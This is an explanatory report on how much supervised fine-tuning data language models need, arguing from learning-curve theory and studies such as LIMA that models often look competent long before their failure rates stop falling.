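# Looking trained and being trained: how much data fine-tuned language models need

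## What fine-tuning is, and the claim that models look trained long before they are

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a given text. Developers usually build one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the program over an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but nothing in its training makes it answer questions. If given a question, it may write more questions, because many web pages contain lists of them.

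Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset to change its behavior. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with the response the model should give. Training works much as it does in pretraining, except that developers often score the model only on how well it predicts the response, not the prompt. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish language models, and *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), on a model built for long research tasks, both describe SFT.

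The second stage uses far less data than the first. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion, less than one percent of that, for supervised fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that followed. Fine-tuning datasets vary enormously in size. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The Polish team used 57,940 examples, about 28 million tokens. The research model got roughly 100,000 examples averaging 45,000 tokens each. That is less than twice as many examples as the Polish team used but about 160 times as many tokens, so any statement about how much data a model needs has to specify whether it counts examples or tokens.

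To find out whether training is working, developers hold some text back and test the model on it; OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* tells customers to split their examples in this way before they begin. One common score is validation loss, the model's average prediction error on the held-out text. For N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it).

With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.5 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability of about 3 percent, and a loss of 2 means about 13.5 percent. Loss takes little compute to measure and picks up very small changes, but it is hard to interpret. A fall from 2.1 to 2.0 does not show whether the model will still lose track of who is speaking in a dialogue.

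A learning curve plots such a score against the amount of training data. To make one for fine-tuning, a researcher could train three copies of one base model on 1, 10 and 100 percent of a dataset and plot each copy's score. If the score is still improving at the right-hand end of the curve, the model is undertrained, meaning that more data of the same kind would make it better. Where the curve goes flat, the model has reached saturation on that measure.

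### A comment from 2021

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, offered $1.2 million in prizes and budget for a new dataset. It wanted interactive stories annotated with the storyteller's thoughts, and planned to retrain a large pretrained model on them so that the model would write out intermediate reasoning that people could read (MIRI, 2021). It guessed that this would take about 100 stories, or 30 million words. A reader commenting on the announcement asked whether anyone had fine-tuned a model on small datasets of increasing size to see how much data was really needed. The writer nostalgebraist, who had fine-tuned many models to run a bot on the blogging site Tumblr, replied with a short, clear statement of the claim this report examines.

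According to the comment, performance tends to improve gradually with more data or a larger model, over multiple orders of magnitude (factors of ten). There is normally no threshold at which the model suddenly has the skill. A model needs little data before a human reader thinks "hey, it kinda gets it!", but it may need several orders of magnitude more before extra data stops helping. The comment's last claim is that a half-trained model usually fails at random some percentage of the time across the whole task, rather than learning some parts of the task and not others.

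This last part carries most of the weight, because it explains how a reader could be fooled. Writing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, the same person had already drawn a comparison with a maths test. A student who scores 50 percent has probably learned the techniques for half the questions, or got tired halfway through. A language model with the same score may be capable of every question and fail half of them unpredictably, or fail some that say "solve for X" when it could have answered them if they had said "find X". An examiner can expose the student's gap with one well-chosen question. With the model there may be no such question to choose, and the examiner has to count failures over many attempts. A mistake that turns up once in 200 samples, the essay points out, is invisible to someone meeting the model for the first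 time. (The essay is about making models larger, not about adding fine-tuning data, and it opens with a warning that its author no longer stood by all of it.)

In the comment, Nostalgebraist described fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, on samples of different sizes from a collection of Tumblr posts. The full collection was around 120 million words, about four times the size of MIRI's proposed dataset. Validation loss had not reached diminishing returns even with all of the data. This matched Nostalgebraist's impression from reading the output, where the model still sometimes made mistakes with Tumblr slang and the layout of conversations on the site.

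These results support the claim of smooth improvement, but only for one model and one kind of text. They also show that this model's saturation point on this measure was beyond 120 million words, but not how far beyond. Because the results consist only of loss figures, they don't show when a reader would have been impressed. The "several orders of magnitude" therefore rests on one experienced person's memory of many fine-tuning runs, and the comment qualifies it with "may".

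A later report on the same base model shows how hard it is to estimate the missing number. Willison (2023) reported that Databricks had fine-tuned GPT-J on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, which turned a model that was very hard to interact with into one that "felt a lot more like ChatGPT". So 52,000 examples were enough for an early impression, but Willison does not say whether 500 would have been enough too. Chat is also a different task from writing Tumblr posts, so a ratio between the two figures would not be meaningful.

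The comment also says that a few unusual tasks, such as arithmetic, behave differently. The essay gives some idea of how they differ. Its author then knew of only one case, GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, where a skill seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. An addendum qualifies this with preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative test suite, which included two examples of smooth improvement and two of a sudden jump at around 100 billion parameters. Those jumps came with increases in model size, so they do not show that adding fine-tuning data also produces jumps. Still, they suggest that smooth improvement is common but not universal. Where a skill does appear suddenly, there may be hardly any interval in which a model looks competent without being so.

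### The gap as a ratio

It helps to give the claim a number, even one that is rarely measured. Call the plausible stage the point at which a casual reader of a few outputs would say that the model has the behavior. The gap is then

G = (data needed for saturation) ÷ (data needed for the plausible stage).

If 1,000 examples produce a convincing demonstration and the model keeps improving until 100,000, the gap G is 100,000/1,000, or 100. If G is close to 1, the model stops improving at about the time it starts to look good, and the claim fails for that task. Nostalgebraist's "several orders of magnitude" would put G in the thousands, or at least the hundreds.

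Both quantities depend on more than the model. Saturation, for example, means that more data no longer *measurably* improves the model, so it also depends on the test. If a model gives acceptable answers 90 percent of the time, a test of 100 prompts has a standard error of 3 percentage points. An improvement to 92 percent is too small to distinguish from noise, and the model appears finished. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.3 points and the same improvement is obvious. The larger test therefore widens the gap between the two quantities, even though the model is the same.

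Flat stretches can also mislead. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a large database of learning curves for general machine-learning methods, reports that about 14 percent of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that at some point they got worse with more data or bent in the wrong direction. The rate may not carry over to language models, but it is a reason not to infer saturation from two neighboring points. Training settings can also produce a false plateau. Gwern's *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* describes a 2019 project to fine-tune GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on verse. The loss was stuck at 2.5 after a night of training. Gwern cut the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the parameters, by a factor of ten and later cut it again, and the loss fell to about 1.95 on the same poems.

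The plausible stage shifts even more, because it depends on who is reading and what they see. By late 2021 nostalgebraist had read tens of thousands of samples and could recognize the one-in-200 mistakes that a newcomer would not. Tumblr's users never saw the model's raw output. In a later account of the bot, nostalgebraist explains that the software drafted about ten candidates for each post and picked one using classifiers, the most important of which predicted how many likes and reblogs a post would get. If half of a model's drafts were nonsense and such a filter could always tell, all ten would be nonsense only once in about a thousand posts.

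How much fine-tuning a model needs also depends on how well it has to perform. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score when it has access to the model's parameters. The program may contain fine-tuning examples, a set of changes to the parameters, or just a prompt, and measuring its length in bits makes these comparable. A higher target can never need a shorter program. On tests of school mathematics, translation and instruction following, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks, while getting a pretrained model's performance to level off typically took megabytes to gigabytes. These figures are upper bounds, since nobody can compute the true minimum, and they measure bits rather than examples. But they fit the pattern that the 2021 comment describes, in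 which early gains require much less than later ones.

The same paper shows why people can draw different conclusions from this shape. It tries to sharpen the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and fine-tuning mostly teaches style and format. Supporters point to results such as a strong instruction-following model made with 1,000 examples. Critics reply that on many tasks performance saturates only after a great deal of fine-tuning. Both observations can be true of the same model, and much of the dispute is about which end of the ratio to look at. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a single program length and score that would count as "superficial" because they see no principled way to choose them. Quoting a single figure for G involves the same kind of choice, and anyone who does so should explain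 how they made it.

### Three conditions that look alike

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse requests for help building weapons, then shows a visitor its responses to ten prompts. Nine are sensible refusals, and the tenth is a muddled answer that gives part of the help requested. The visitor has learned that the model can refuse such requests but doesn't always do so, and still doesn't know what would improve it.

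The model may be undertrained, as the 2021 comment describes, in which case more examples of the same kind would reduce the lapses. Or it may have saturated on a narrow dataset. Every training example may have been a blunt request in English, while the tenth prompt was in Portuguese or wrapped in a short story. Another 50,000 blunt English requests might then do nothing to fix the lapse. Gwern's project had a harmless version of this problem. Its first collection of poems came from Project Gutenberg, an archive of old books, and had almost nothing written after the 1920s. More old poems would not have taught the model contemporary verse, so Gwern added poems from a modern website.

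The remaining possibility is that the base model is too weak. Fine-tuning then teaches it the style of the target behavior but not the substance, however much data the developer adds. The earliest versions of the Tumblr bot had this problem. They used the two largest sizes of GPT-2, fine-tuned on nostalgebraist's own blog. They picked up superficial features of the writing style and mentioned the blog's favorite names and concepts, usually in nonsensical ways, and the text was very incoherent. As better base models came out, nostalgebraist moved the bot to each in turn. By its final months, when it ran on the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 1, it made far more sense.

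That history is suggestive but not a controlled comparison, as the writer acknowledges. The training data changed along with the base models, growing into a huge scrape of other people's blogs in which the original blog was a tiny fraction. This diluted the personal voice, and an extra round of training on the original blog alone restored some of it. The bot therefore became more coherent but, for a while, less like the blogger it imitated. Whether it had improved depended on which of the two was being judged. In 2021, nost had also found each increase in model size, from 774 million parameters up to 6.1 billion, almost imperceptible. The difference showed only after several increases, so a weak base model is hard to recognize by comparing its output with that of a slightly stronger one.

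Separating the three conditions requires changing one thing at a time: adding data of the same kind, then broadening the data, then swapping the base model. Guessing from a single curve is risky. Gwern trained the smallest GPT-2 on the Gutenberg poems for 72 hours on a graphics processor, saw that nearly all of the learning had happened in the first 16, and concluded that the project needed a larger model. The conclusion was reasonable, and larger versions did write better poems. But after a collaborator marked where books and stanzas began and ended in the same corpus, the smallest model was retrained on it and produced verse that Gwern judged competitive with a version three times its size.

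## Why appearance should come first: learning curves and the order of learning

The 2021 comment based its claim on experience and did not explain why models should behave this way. Theory suggests two reasons. If failures fall as a power law of the amount of data, removing the last few percent takes far more data than removing the rest. Networks also tend to learn common, simple patterns before rare or complicated ones, so they first learn what a casual reader is most likely to see. The arithmetic of power laws is certain, but whether real failure rates follow one has to be tested. The argument about learning order combines proofs about toy models with conjecture about real ones.

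### The arithmetic of a power law

The failure rate is the probability that a model breaks the intended behavior on a prompt drawn from a stated set. Under a power law, multiplying the data by a fixed factor always multiplies the failure rate by a fixed factor:

f(D) = f0 × (D0/D)^b.

Here f0 is the failure rate at some starting amount of data D0, and the exponent b sets how quickly failures fall as the data D grows. Reaching a target rate f takes D0 × (f0/f)^(1/b) examples.

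Suppose a model looks trained after 500 examples but still fails on 10 percent of prompts. Someone who reads five outputs has a 59 percent chance of seeing no failures. The developer wants to reduce failures to 1 percent.

| Exponent b | Examples needed for 1% failures | Examples needed if 0.5% of failures can never be removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 180,500 |
| 0.3 | about 1.1 million | about 9.2 million |

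With an exponent of 0.3, the developer needs more than 2,000 times the data that made the model look trained. A shallow learning curve is therefore enough to produce the "several orders of magnitude" mentioned in the comment.

The same curve can easily look flat. With b at 0.3, failures fall from 10 percent at 500 examples to 5 percent at 5,000, 2.5 percent at 50,000 and 1.3 percent at 500,000. On a chart with a linear horizontal axis from zero to 500,000, the drop from 10 to 5 percent takes up the first hundredth of the width. Over the right-hand nine-tenths, the line falls by little more than one percentage point, and most people would say that it had leveled off. If both axes are logarithmic, so that each step along them multiplies by ten, the same numbers form a straight line that is still sloping down. Both charts are accurate, because adding 5,000 examples to 500,000 would reduce failures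 very little, while increasing the total to 5 million would halve them.

The last column of the table adds a floor, c, which more data of the same kind cannot remove:

f(D) = c + (f0 − c) × (D0/D)^b.

Mislabeled examples, or kinds of prompts that the dataset never covers, could put a floor under the error rate. A floor of half a percent multiplies the amount of data needed to reach 1 percent by between two and nine, and a floor of 1 percent puts that target out of reach. But a high floor can make the gap between looking trained and being trained disappear. With a floor of 9 percent, a model that looked trained at 10 percent would be nearly as good as this data could make it.

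### Exponents in real fine-tuning

The outcome therefore depends entirely on b and c. In pretraining the exponents are small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives 0.095 for the effect of dataset size on loss, so halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much data.

There are fewer measurements for fine-tuning. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to predict review labels on samples from a pool of 5,000, with ten training runs at each sample size. The variance of the prediction errors closely followed a power law with an exponent of 0.318 and a floor of 2.17. At that rate, cutting the variance above the floor to a tenth takes about 1,400 times the data. But the fitted curve puts total variance at about 3.7 after 500 reviews and 2.9 after 5,000, and much of the remaining variance is the floor. The gap in quality can therefore be modest even when the exponent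 is small.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used data from customers of Baseten, a company that hosts AI models. Tripling the examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered validation loss by about 20 percent on one dataset and 8 percent on another. The three model sizes they tried, from 4 to 14 billion parameters, improved almost equally. These results imply exponents of roughly 0.2 and 0.08 over this range of examples, although the researchers call the test a local check and do not claim a full scaling law. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that some loss remains for any model, because the next word is rarely fully determined by what came before. The measured losses include this floor, so the exponents understate how fast the removable loss falls.

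None of these exponents describes a failure rate. The closest figure comes from probing, a related technique in which researchers train a small classifier, or probe, to read a property such as truth from a language model's internal activity. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the probe error for one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.21 with 1,000 labels to 0.111 with a million, an exponent of about 0.09. The error fell more slowly than in any row of the table, but training a probe, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the language model unchanged.

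Loss is an unreliable substitute for the failure rate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse while the overall loss follows a smooth power law. O'Neill and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they trained repeatedly on the same 5,000 examples. Validation loss was lowest after about two passes and then rose, by 40 to 120 percent on the harder tasks, while task scores from an automated judge held steady or improved through eight passes. Most scaling laws don't cover repeated training on the same examples. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) notes that existing laws for document search assume the model sees each example once, although practical fine-tuning usually repeats them. The failure-rate formula is best used to work out how much data a given exponent would require.

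### Common cases first

A very simple learner shows where a power law might come from. Suppose the learner handles a situation correctly if it has met that situation in training, and otherwise fails. If situation k turns up with probability p_k, then after D examples the failure rate is

f(D) = Σ p_k × (1 − p_k)^D.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) explains that when all K situations are equally common, the failure rate is close to e^(−D/K). Failures then fall exponentially, so going from 10 percent to 1 percent takes only twice as much data.

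Items in language are rarely equally common. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and many are very rare. Suppose the item of rank k has probability p_k proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is positive. After D examples, the learner has probably met every item more common than about 1 in D, which means the items down to a rank of about D^(1/(1+a)). The items beyond rank n have a combined probability proportional to n^−a, so the failure rate falls as D^−(a/(1+a)). Because a/(1+a) is always below 1, cutting failures tenfold takes more than ten times the data. If a is 1, the exponent is 0.5, as in the middle row of the table. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) fits such a curve to a task built from the first 20,469 words of a book and reports a reasonably good but not perfect match, since a finite vocabulary strictly gives a sum of exponentials rather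 than a power law.

Appearance may come first because every response in a fine-tuning set has the right format and tone, and many share stock phrases, so the model sees these patterns almost immediately. A disguised request in Portuguese, however, may occur only once in 10,000 examples. Someone who tests the model on ordinary prompts will mostly see cases it has already learned to handle, because those prompts include each kind of situation about as often as the training data did.

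That neural networks learn like this is a conjecture. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that networks acquire indivisible skills in order of usefulness, and that how often each skill is needed in text follows a power law. They tested the idea on 500 small logic puzzles, with the power law's parameter *a* set at 0.4. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly in line with the predicted exponent of about 0.29. In real language models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a particular model size, but on most it fell in several stages, as if many skills contributed.

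That complication matters for the 2021 comment's claim that a half-trained model fails at random across the whole task. The simple learner instead fails only in situations it has not met, so an examiner who knew which situations were rare could find the failures. Failures would look random only if the missing skills were spread across the categories people use to sort prompts, which is possible when most predictions depend on many skills.

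Other theories lead to different exponents. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "domino" model in which networks learn skills one after another. With a at 0.4, cutting the loss tenfold would take about 320 times as much training, compared with about 3,200 times under the frequency account. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) raises a more serious problem for the frequency account. It recovers that account's exponent, a/(1+a), for classification, but in next-token prediction, which supervised fine-tuning uses, rare patterns still need more data without setting the exponent. There, the loss falls slowly because the network gradually learns connections between more distant parts of the text.

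### Simple patterns first

On that analysis, complexity matters as well as rarity, and separate research supports this. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) studied a single artificial neuron theoretically and then ran experiments on image classifiers. The networks first relied on simple statistics, such as averages and how pairs of inputs vary together, and used more complex patterns only later. This held even for networks already pretrained on a large photo collection, which makes the finding more relevant to fine-tuning.

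Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, extended the finding to language. They generated two kinds of nonsense text. The first matched real text only in how common each token was, and the second also matched which tokens tend to follow which. They then measured the loss of Pythia, a family of open models, on both kinds at many points during pretraining. Loss on the first kind reached its lowest point early, and loss on the second kind did so slightly later. They also give a mathematical argument for expecting this order, but present it as motivation rather than proof.

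The same ordering appears in tasks that a person would recognize. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked nine models' performance on 91 small tasks during pretraining. The models learned to copy first, then to perform simple operations on words, and only later to do multistep arithmetic and reasoning. They mostly learned tasks with two or more steps, such as changing "run" to "running" and then putting it in capitals, after learning the individual steps. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. By analogy, a model should learn to refuse a request before it learns to make an exception for pharmacists.

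However, the order was consistent only when Liu and colleagues recorded the moment a model passed a fixed accuracy, not when they recorded the moment it came close to its own best score. The first measure roughly corresponds to the plausible stage, and the second to saturation. The evidence is therefore stronger on which behaviors will appear first than on which will be finished first.

### What fine-tuning changes in a text

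Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared Llama 2, a base model from Meta, with its chat version in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in its answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The exceptions clustered near the start of the response and were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

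Later work qualifies this picture. *The Imitation Game* (2026) used the same method on a model fine-tuned for reasoning and found a similar share of unchanged positions, 78.9 percent, but the changed tokens involved calculation, tracking constraints and making decisions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, examined models after reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. Training had changed almost nothing at more than 83 percent of positions in one model and 98 percent in another. Yet restoring a small number of the base model's choices in the text lowered performance to the base model's level, so a small share of changed tokens can account for most of the benefit. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

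These comparisons look only at the finished model. To see what it learns when, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers. They then had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts so that only one thing changed. In one set of rewrites the topic changed, so that an abstract about a rare tumor became one about financial fraud. In others the academic style became casual or turned into rap, or the facts became false. For two versions A and B of a text,

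log [p(A)/p(B)] = loss(B) − loss(A),

with loss summed over the text. Averaged over many pairs, this difference shows how strongly a model prefers, say, academic style when the topic and facts stay the same.

The models quickly learned to prefer biomedical topics and academic style in the first ten or so tokens of a text, within 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. Their preference for true statements over false ones grew slowly and steadily, and accounted for only a small part of the total fall in loss. When Zhang and Wu trained only a few hundredths of a percent of the parameters, the models learned topic and style about as well as before, but noticeably fewer facts from the larger datasets.

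This is the closest thing to a direct demonstration that appearance comes first in fine-tuning. It differs from the case at issue because the models trained on documents rather than on prompts and responses, and many of the facts were probably new to them. Deeper into the text, the preference for the training style was also weaker and still growing as the data increased, so the models had not finished learning style early.

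Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze a base Llama 2 model except for its last layer, which converts the model's internal state into scores for each possible token, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version. The layer can change which words the model produces but not the earlier processing, so they call what it learns "superficial knowledge". With this layer, the model fully matched the chat version on tests of toxic language and plainly harmful requests. The layer supplied 78 percent of the chat model's gain on a test of truthfulness and an average of 58 percent on school mathematics.

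In one of their examples, a question asks for the total cost of some pastries. The base model adds three prices without multiplying by the quantities. With the new last layer, it explains its plan and correctly works out the cost of each item as $204, $160 and $330, but gives the total as $894 instead of $694. Anyone skimming the answer would take it for the work of a trained model. Raghavendra, summarizing more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, also observes that a little supervised fine-tuning gives a model the style of step-by-step reasoning, though the reasoning is not always correct.

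The experiment doesn't show how many examples a model needs to learn either kind of knowledge. Chen and colleagues trained the layer on the chat model's probabilities for every possible token, which carry far more information than a written response.

### If pretraining has already supplied the skill

The gap may be small if pretraining has already given the model the skill and fine-tuning only selects it. Suppose a base model could adopt any of 1,000 equally likely behaviors, and each example doubles the odds in favor of the right one. The chance of a wrong behavior falls below 10 percent after 14 examples and below 1 percent after 17, a gap of only three examples. Real training is less tidy, but the calculation shows why selecting a behavior can take far fewer examples than learning one.

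There is good evidence for selection. Lin and colleagues also tried putting three well-styled examples in the base model's prompt, without training the model further. With strong base models, this matched or beat some fine-tuned versions on their tests. When Chen and colleagues applied the same method to the smallest Llama 2, the prompt selected a manner of answering, but most of the mathematical skill was still missing. A measure of harmful answers fell from 0.66 to 0.07, compared with zero for the chat model. Accuracy in school mathematics rose only from 3.7 to 4.9 percent, compared with 23 percent for the chat model.

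Researchers have built this idea into scaling laws. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, proposed

L(D) = B/(D_l + D^β) + E,

where L is the loss, E is the floor, B and β are fitted constants, and D_l represents what the model learned about the task in pretraining. If β is 0.5 and D_l is 100, the model starts as though it had already seen 10,000 examples. The first 100 real ones remove only 9 percent of the removable loss, and it takes 10,000 to remove half. On logarithmic axes the curve is nearly flat at first and only later bends down into a power law. Across 30 models, three tasks and datasets of 200 to 1.6 million examples, this law fitted much better than one without D_l. *LENSLLM* (2025) describes the same two phases.

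The law partly supports the objection. A model with a large D_l starts close to its floor, so fine-tuning can improve it only a little. But a developer who sees hardly any change between 200 and 400 examples and concludes that the model has saturated may be wrong, because the curve can also be flat before the loss starts to fall. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a term for the "transfer gap", the loss that would remain without fine-tuning however long pretraining went on. Where that term is near zero, selection should be enough.

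The accounts predict different learning curves, especially if a researcher sorts the failures by type:

| Account | Overall failure rate as data grows | Failures sorted by type |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of an existing skill | Drops within tens of examples, then stays level | Whatever the base model could not do remains |
| Common cases first | Straight line on logarithmic axes, with b below 1 | Common cases near zero, rare ones barely changed |
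| Simple patterns first | No single formula | Format and tone level off early, conditional rules later, even when equally common |
| Random failure, as in the 2021 comment | Smooth decline over several orders of magnitude | All types decline together |

Different parts of one behavior can require different amounts of data. A base model's training data contains many polite refusals, so a few dozen examples may be enough to make the model produce them. That data probably contains much less about which chemistry questions a particular developer wants refused, so the model has to learn that boundary from the fine-tuning examples, including the rare ones.

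## Experiments that vary the amount of fine-tuning data

Many experiments that vary the amount of fine-tuning data respond to one 2023 paper, which argued that very little data is enough.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). They reasoned that if fine-tuning mostly teaches style and format, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model "sufficiently". They did not define "sufficiently", and Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute much of the later dispute to such imprecision.

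Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. The prompts varied widely, but the responses shared the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model, 65 percent of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples.

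Zhou and colleagues graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 that failed to do what the prompt asked. The failure rate was 12 percent, but with so few answers the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 24 percent. LIMA could clearly produce plausible answers, but it was not reliable. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak response.

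The comparison with the 52,000-example model changed the quality of the data as well as the quantity. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied only the quantity. They fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter Llama on filtered Stack Exchange answers, repeatedly doubling the number of examples until it was 16 times the original. If the smallest set had 2,000 examples, the size they used in neighboring tests, the largest had 32,000. ChatGPT graded five responses to each test prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6, and the average grade did not improve as the number of examples grew.

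This is good evidence that average helpfulness plateaus early, but it is weaker evidence about failures. If more data halved the failure rate from 12 to 6 percent, and a failed answer scored three points lower than a good one, the average would rise by only 0.18 points on the six-point scale, which is easy to miss.

Critics raised related objections soon after the paper appeared. The headline figure of 43 percent counted ties as successes, and workers preferred GPT-4's answer outright in the other 57 percent of cases. Zhou and colleagues had run no standard benchmarks and had written 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. Critics also argued that a preference test rewards answers that are slightly better on average, whereas a developer may care far more about one abusive answer in ten. Defenders replied that human comparisons are more trustworthy because benchmark questions can leak into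 pretraining data, and that GPT-4 was the hardest available opponent.

### A direct test on tasks with right answers

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) replaced the preference test with tasks that have a correct answer or a checkable requirement. They fine-tuned base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 training examples, stopping at a smaller size where a dataset had too few examples.

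The tasks were school mathematics, coding, following detailed instructions, and answering questions that require two facts in sequence, such as what government post the actress who played a certain film character later held. The instruction-following experiments used two training sets, Conifer, whose prompts contain constraints like those in the test, and Dolly, whose prompts are ordinary requests such as how to start running.

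On every task, accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P = a × D^(1/b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. The table applies their constants for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Task | Largest training set | Fitted accuracy at 100 examples | Fitted accuracy at the largest set | Accuracy multiplied by, for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7,500 | 36% | 62% | 1.35 |
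| Two-fact questions | 2,700 | 21% | 32% | 1.34 |
| Instructions (Conifer) | 5,000 | 46% | 64% | 1.21 |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 10,000 | 38% | 48% | 1.12 |
| Coding | 10,000 | 33% | 40% | 1.10 |

The fits are approximate. For two-fact questions, the formula gives 28 percent at 1,000 examples, but a model trained on that many scores 36 percent elsewhere in the paper. The test had only 100 questions, so noise of several points is expected. The mathematics result is better supported, because Raghavendra and colleagues saw the same upward trend on a private set of similar problems, which they used in case the public ones had leaked into pretraining.

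The researchers then examined what the extra examples taught the models. They collected the wrong answers that two Llama 3 models gave to mathematics problems and two-fact questions before fine-tuning, after 100 examples, after 1,000 and after the full dataset. GPT-4o labeled each answer for errors of format and reasoning, and in mathematics also for errors of arithmetic. An answer had a format error if it did not break the problem into sub-questions or did not end with a clearly marked result. One answer could have several kinds of error.

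Format errors had largely disappeared by 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full dataset. Raghavendra and colleagues warn that someone who glanced at the 100-example model's answers could wrongly conclude that it had learned the task. Their warning is very close to the claim in the 2021 comment.

The paper also reports that total mistakes correlate more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors. This adds little evidence, because both correlations are high and come from only four amounts of training. The error counts are better evidence, though they depend on GPT-4o's labels and a narrow definition of format.

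For mathematics, these results put a lower limit of 75 on G, the gap between the plausible stage and saturation, because the model had the right format by 100 examples and was still improving at 7,500. G could be much larger, since nobody tried fewer than 100 examples and the dataset ran out before the model stopped improving. At 100 examples, the model's answers were plausible only to a reader who didn't check the sums, because nearly two in three were wrong.

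Another experiment is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches only style. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote 100 news items about events that happened after Llama 3's pretraining data ended. They trained the base model on these items, along with a copy that had first been trained on questions requiring two facts. On questions that required combining the news with an older fact, the base model got 37 percent right and the copy got 55 percent. The copy's earlier training contained none of the news, so it had apparently become better at using new information.

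### A power law in accuracy is not a power law in failures

The formula for accuracy looks like the failure-rate formula in the previous section, but with enough data it gives accuracies above 100 percent, whereas a power law in the failure rate never reaches zero. In the mathematics row of the table, each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by 1.35. The corresponding failure rate is 64 percent at 100 examples, 52 percent at 1,000, 35 percent at 10,000 and 12 percent at 100,000, and it reaches zero at around 280,000. The accuracy formula must therefore stop holding before that point.

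Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of formula. Under the accuracy formula, the model would fail on 1 percent of problems after about 260,000 examples. If failures instead follow a power law with the slope they had between 1,000 and 7,500 examples, an exponent of about 0.16, reaching 1 percent would take about 40 trillion examples. The two formulas agree exactly at 1,000 and 7,500 examples, but these forecasts differ by a factor of more than 100 million.

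These two figures are not predictions, but they show that measurements made while a model still fails on a third of problems can't be used to work out how much data the last few percent will require. Even the best model in the study, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, reaches only 86 percent in mathematics on its fitted curve. Raghavendra and colleagues' results suggest that performance improves gradually as data increases about a hundredfold, but they don't cover the range that matters most for safety.

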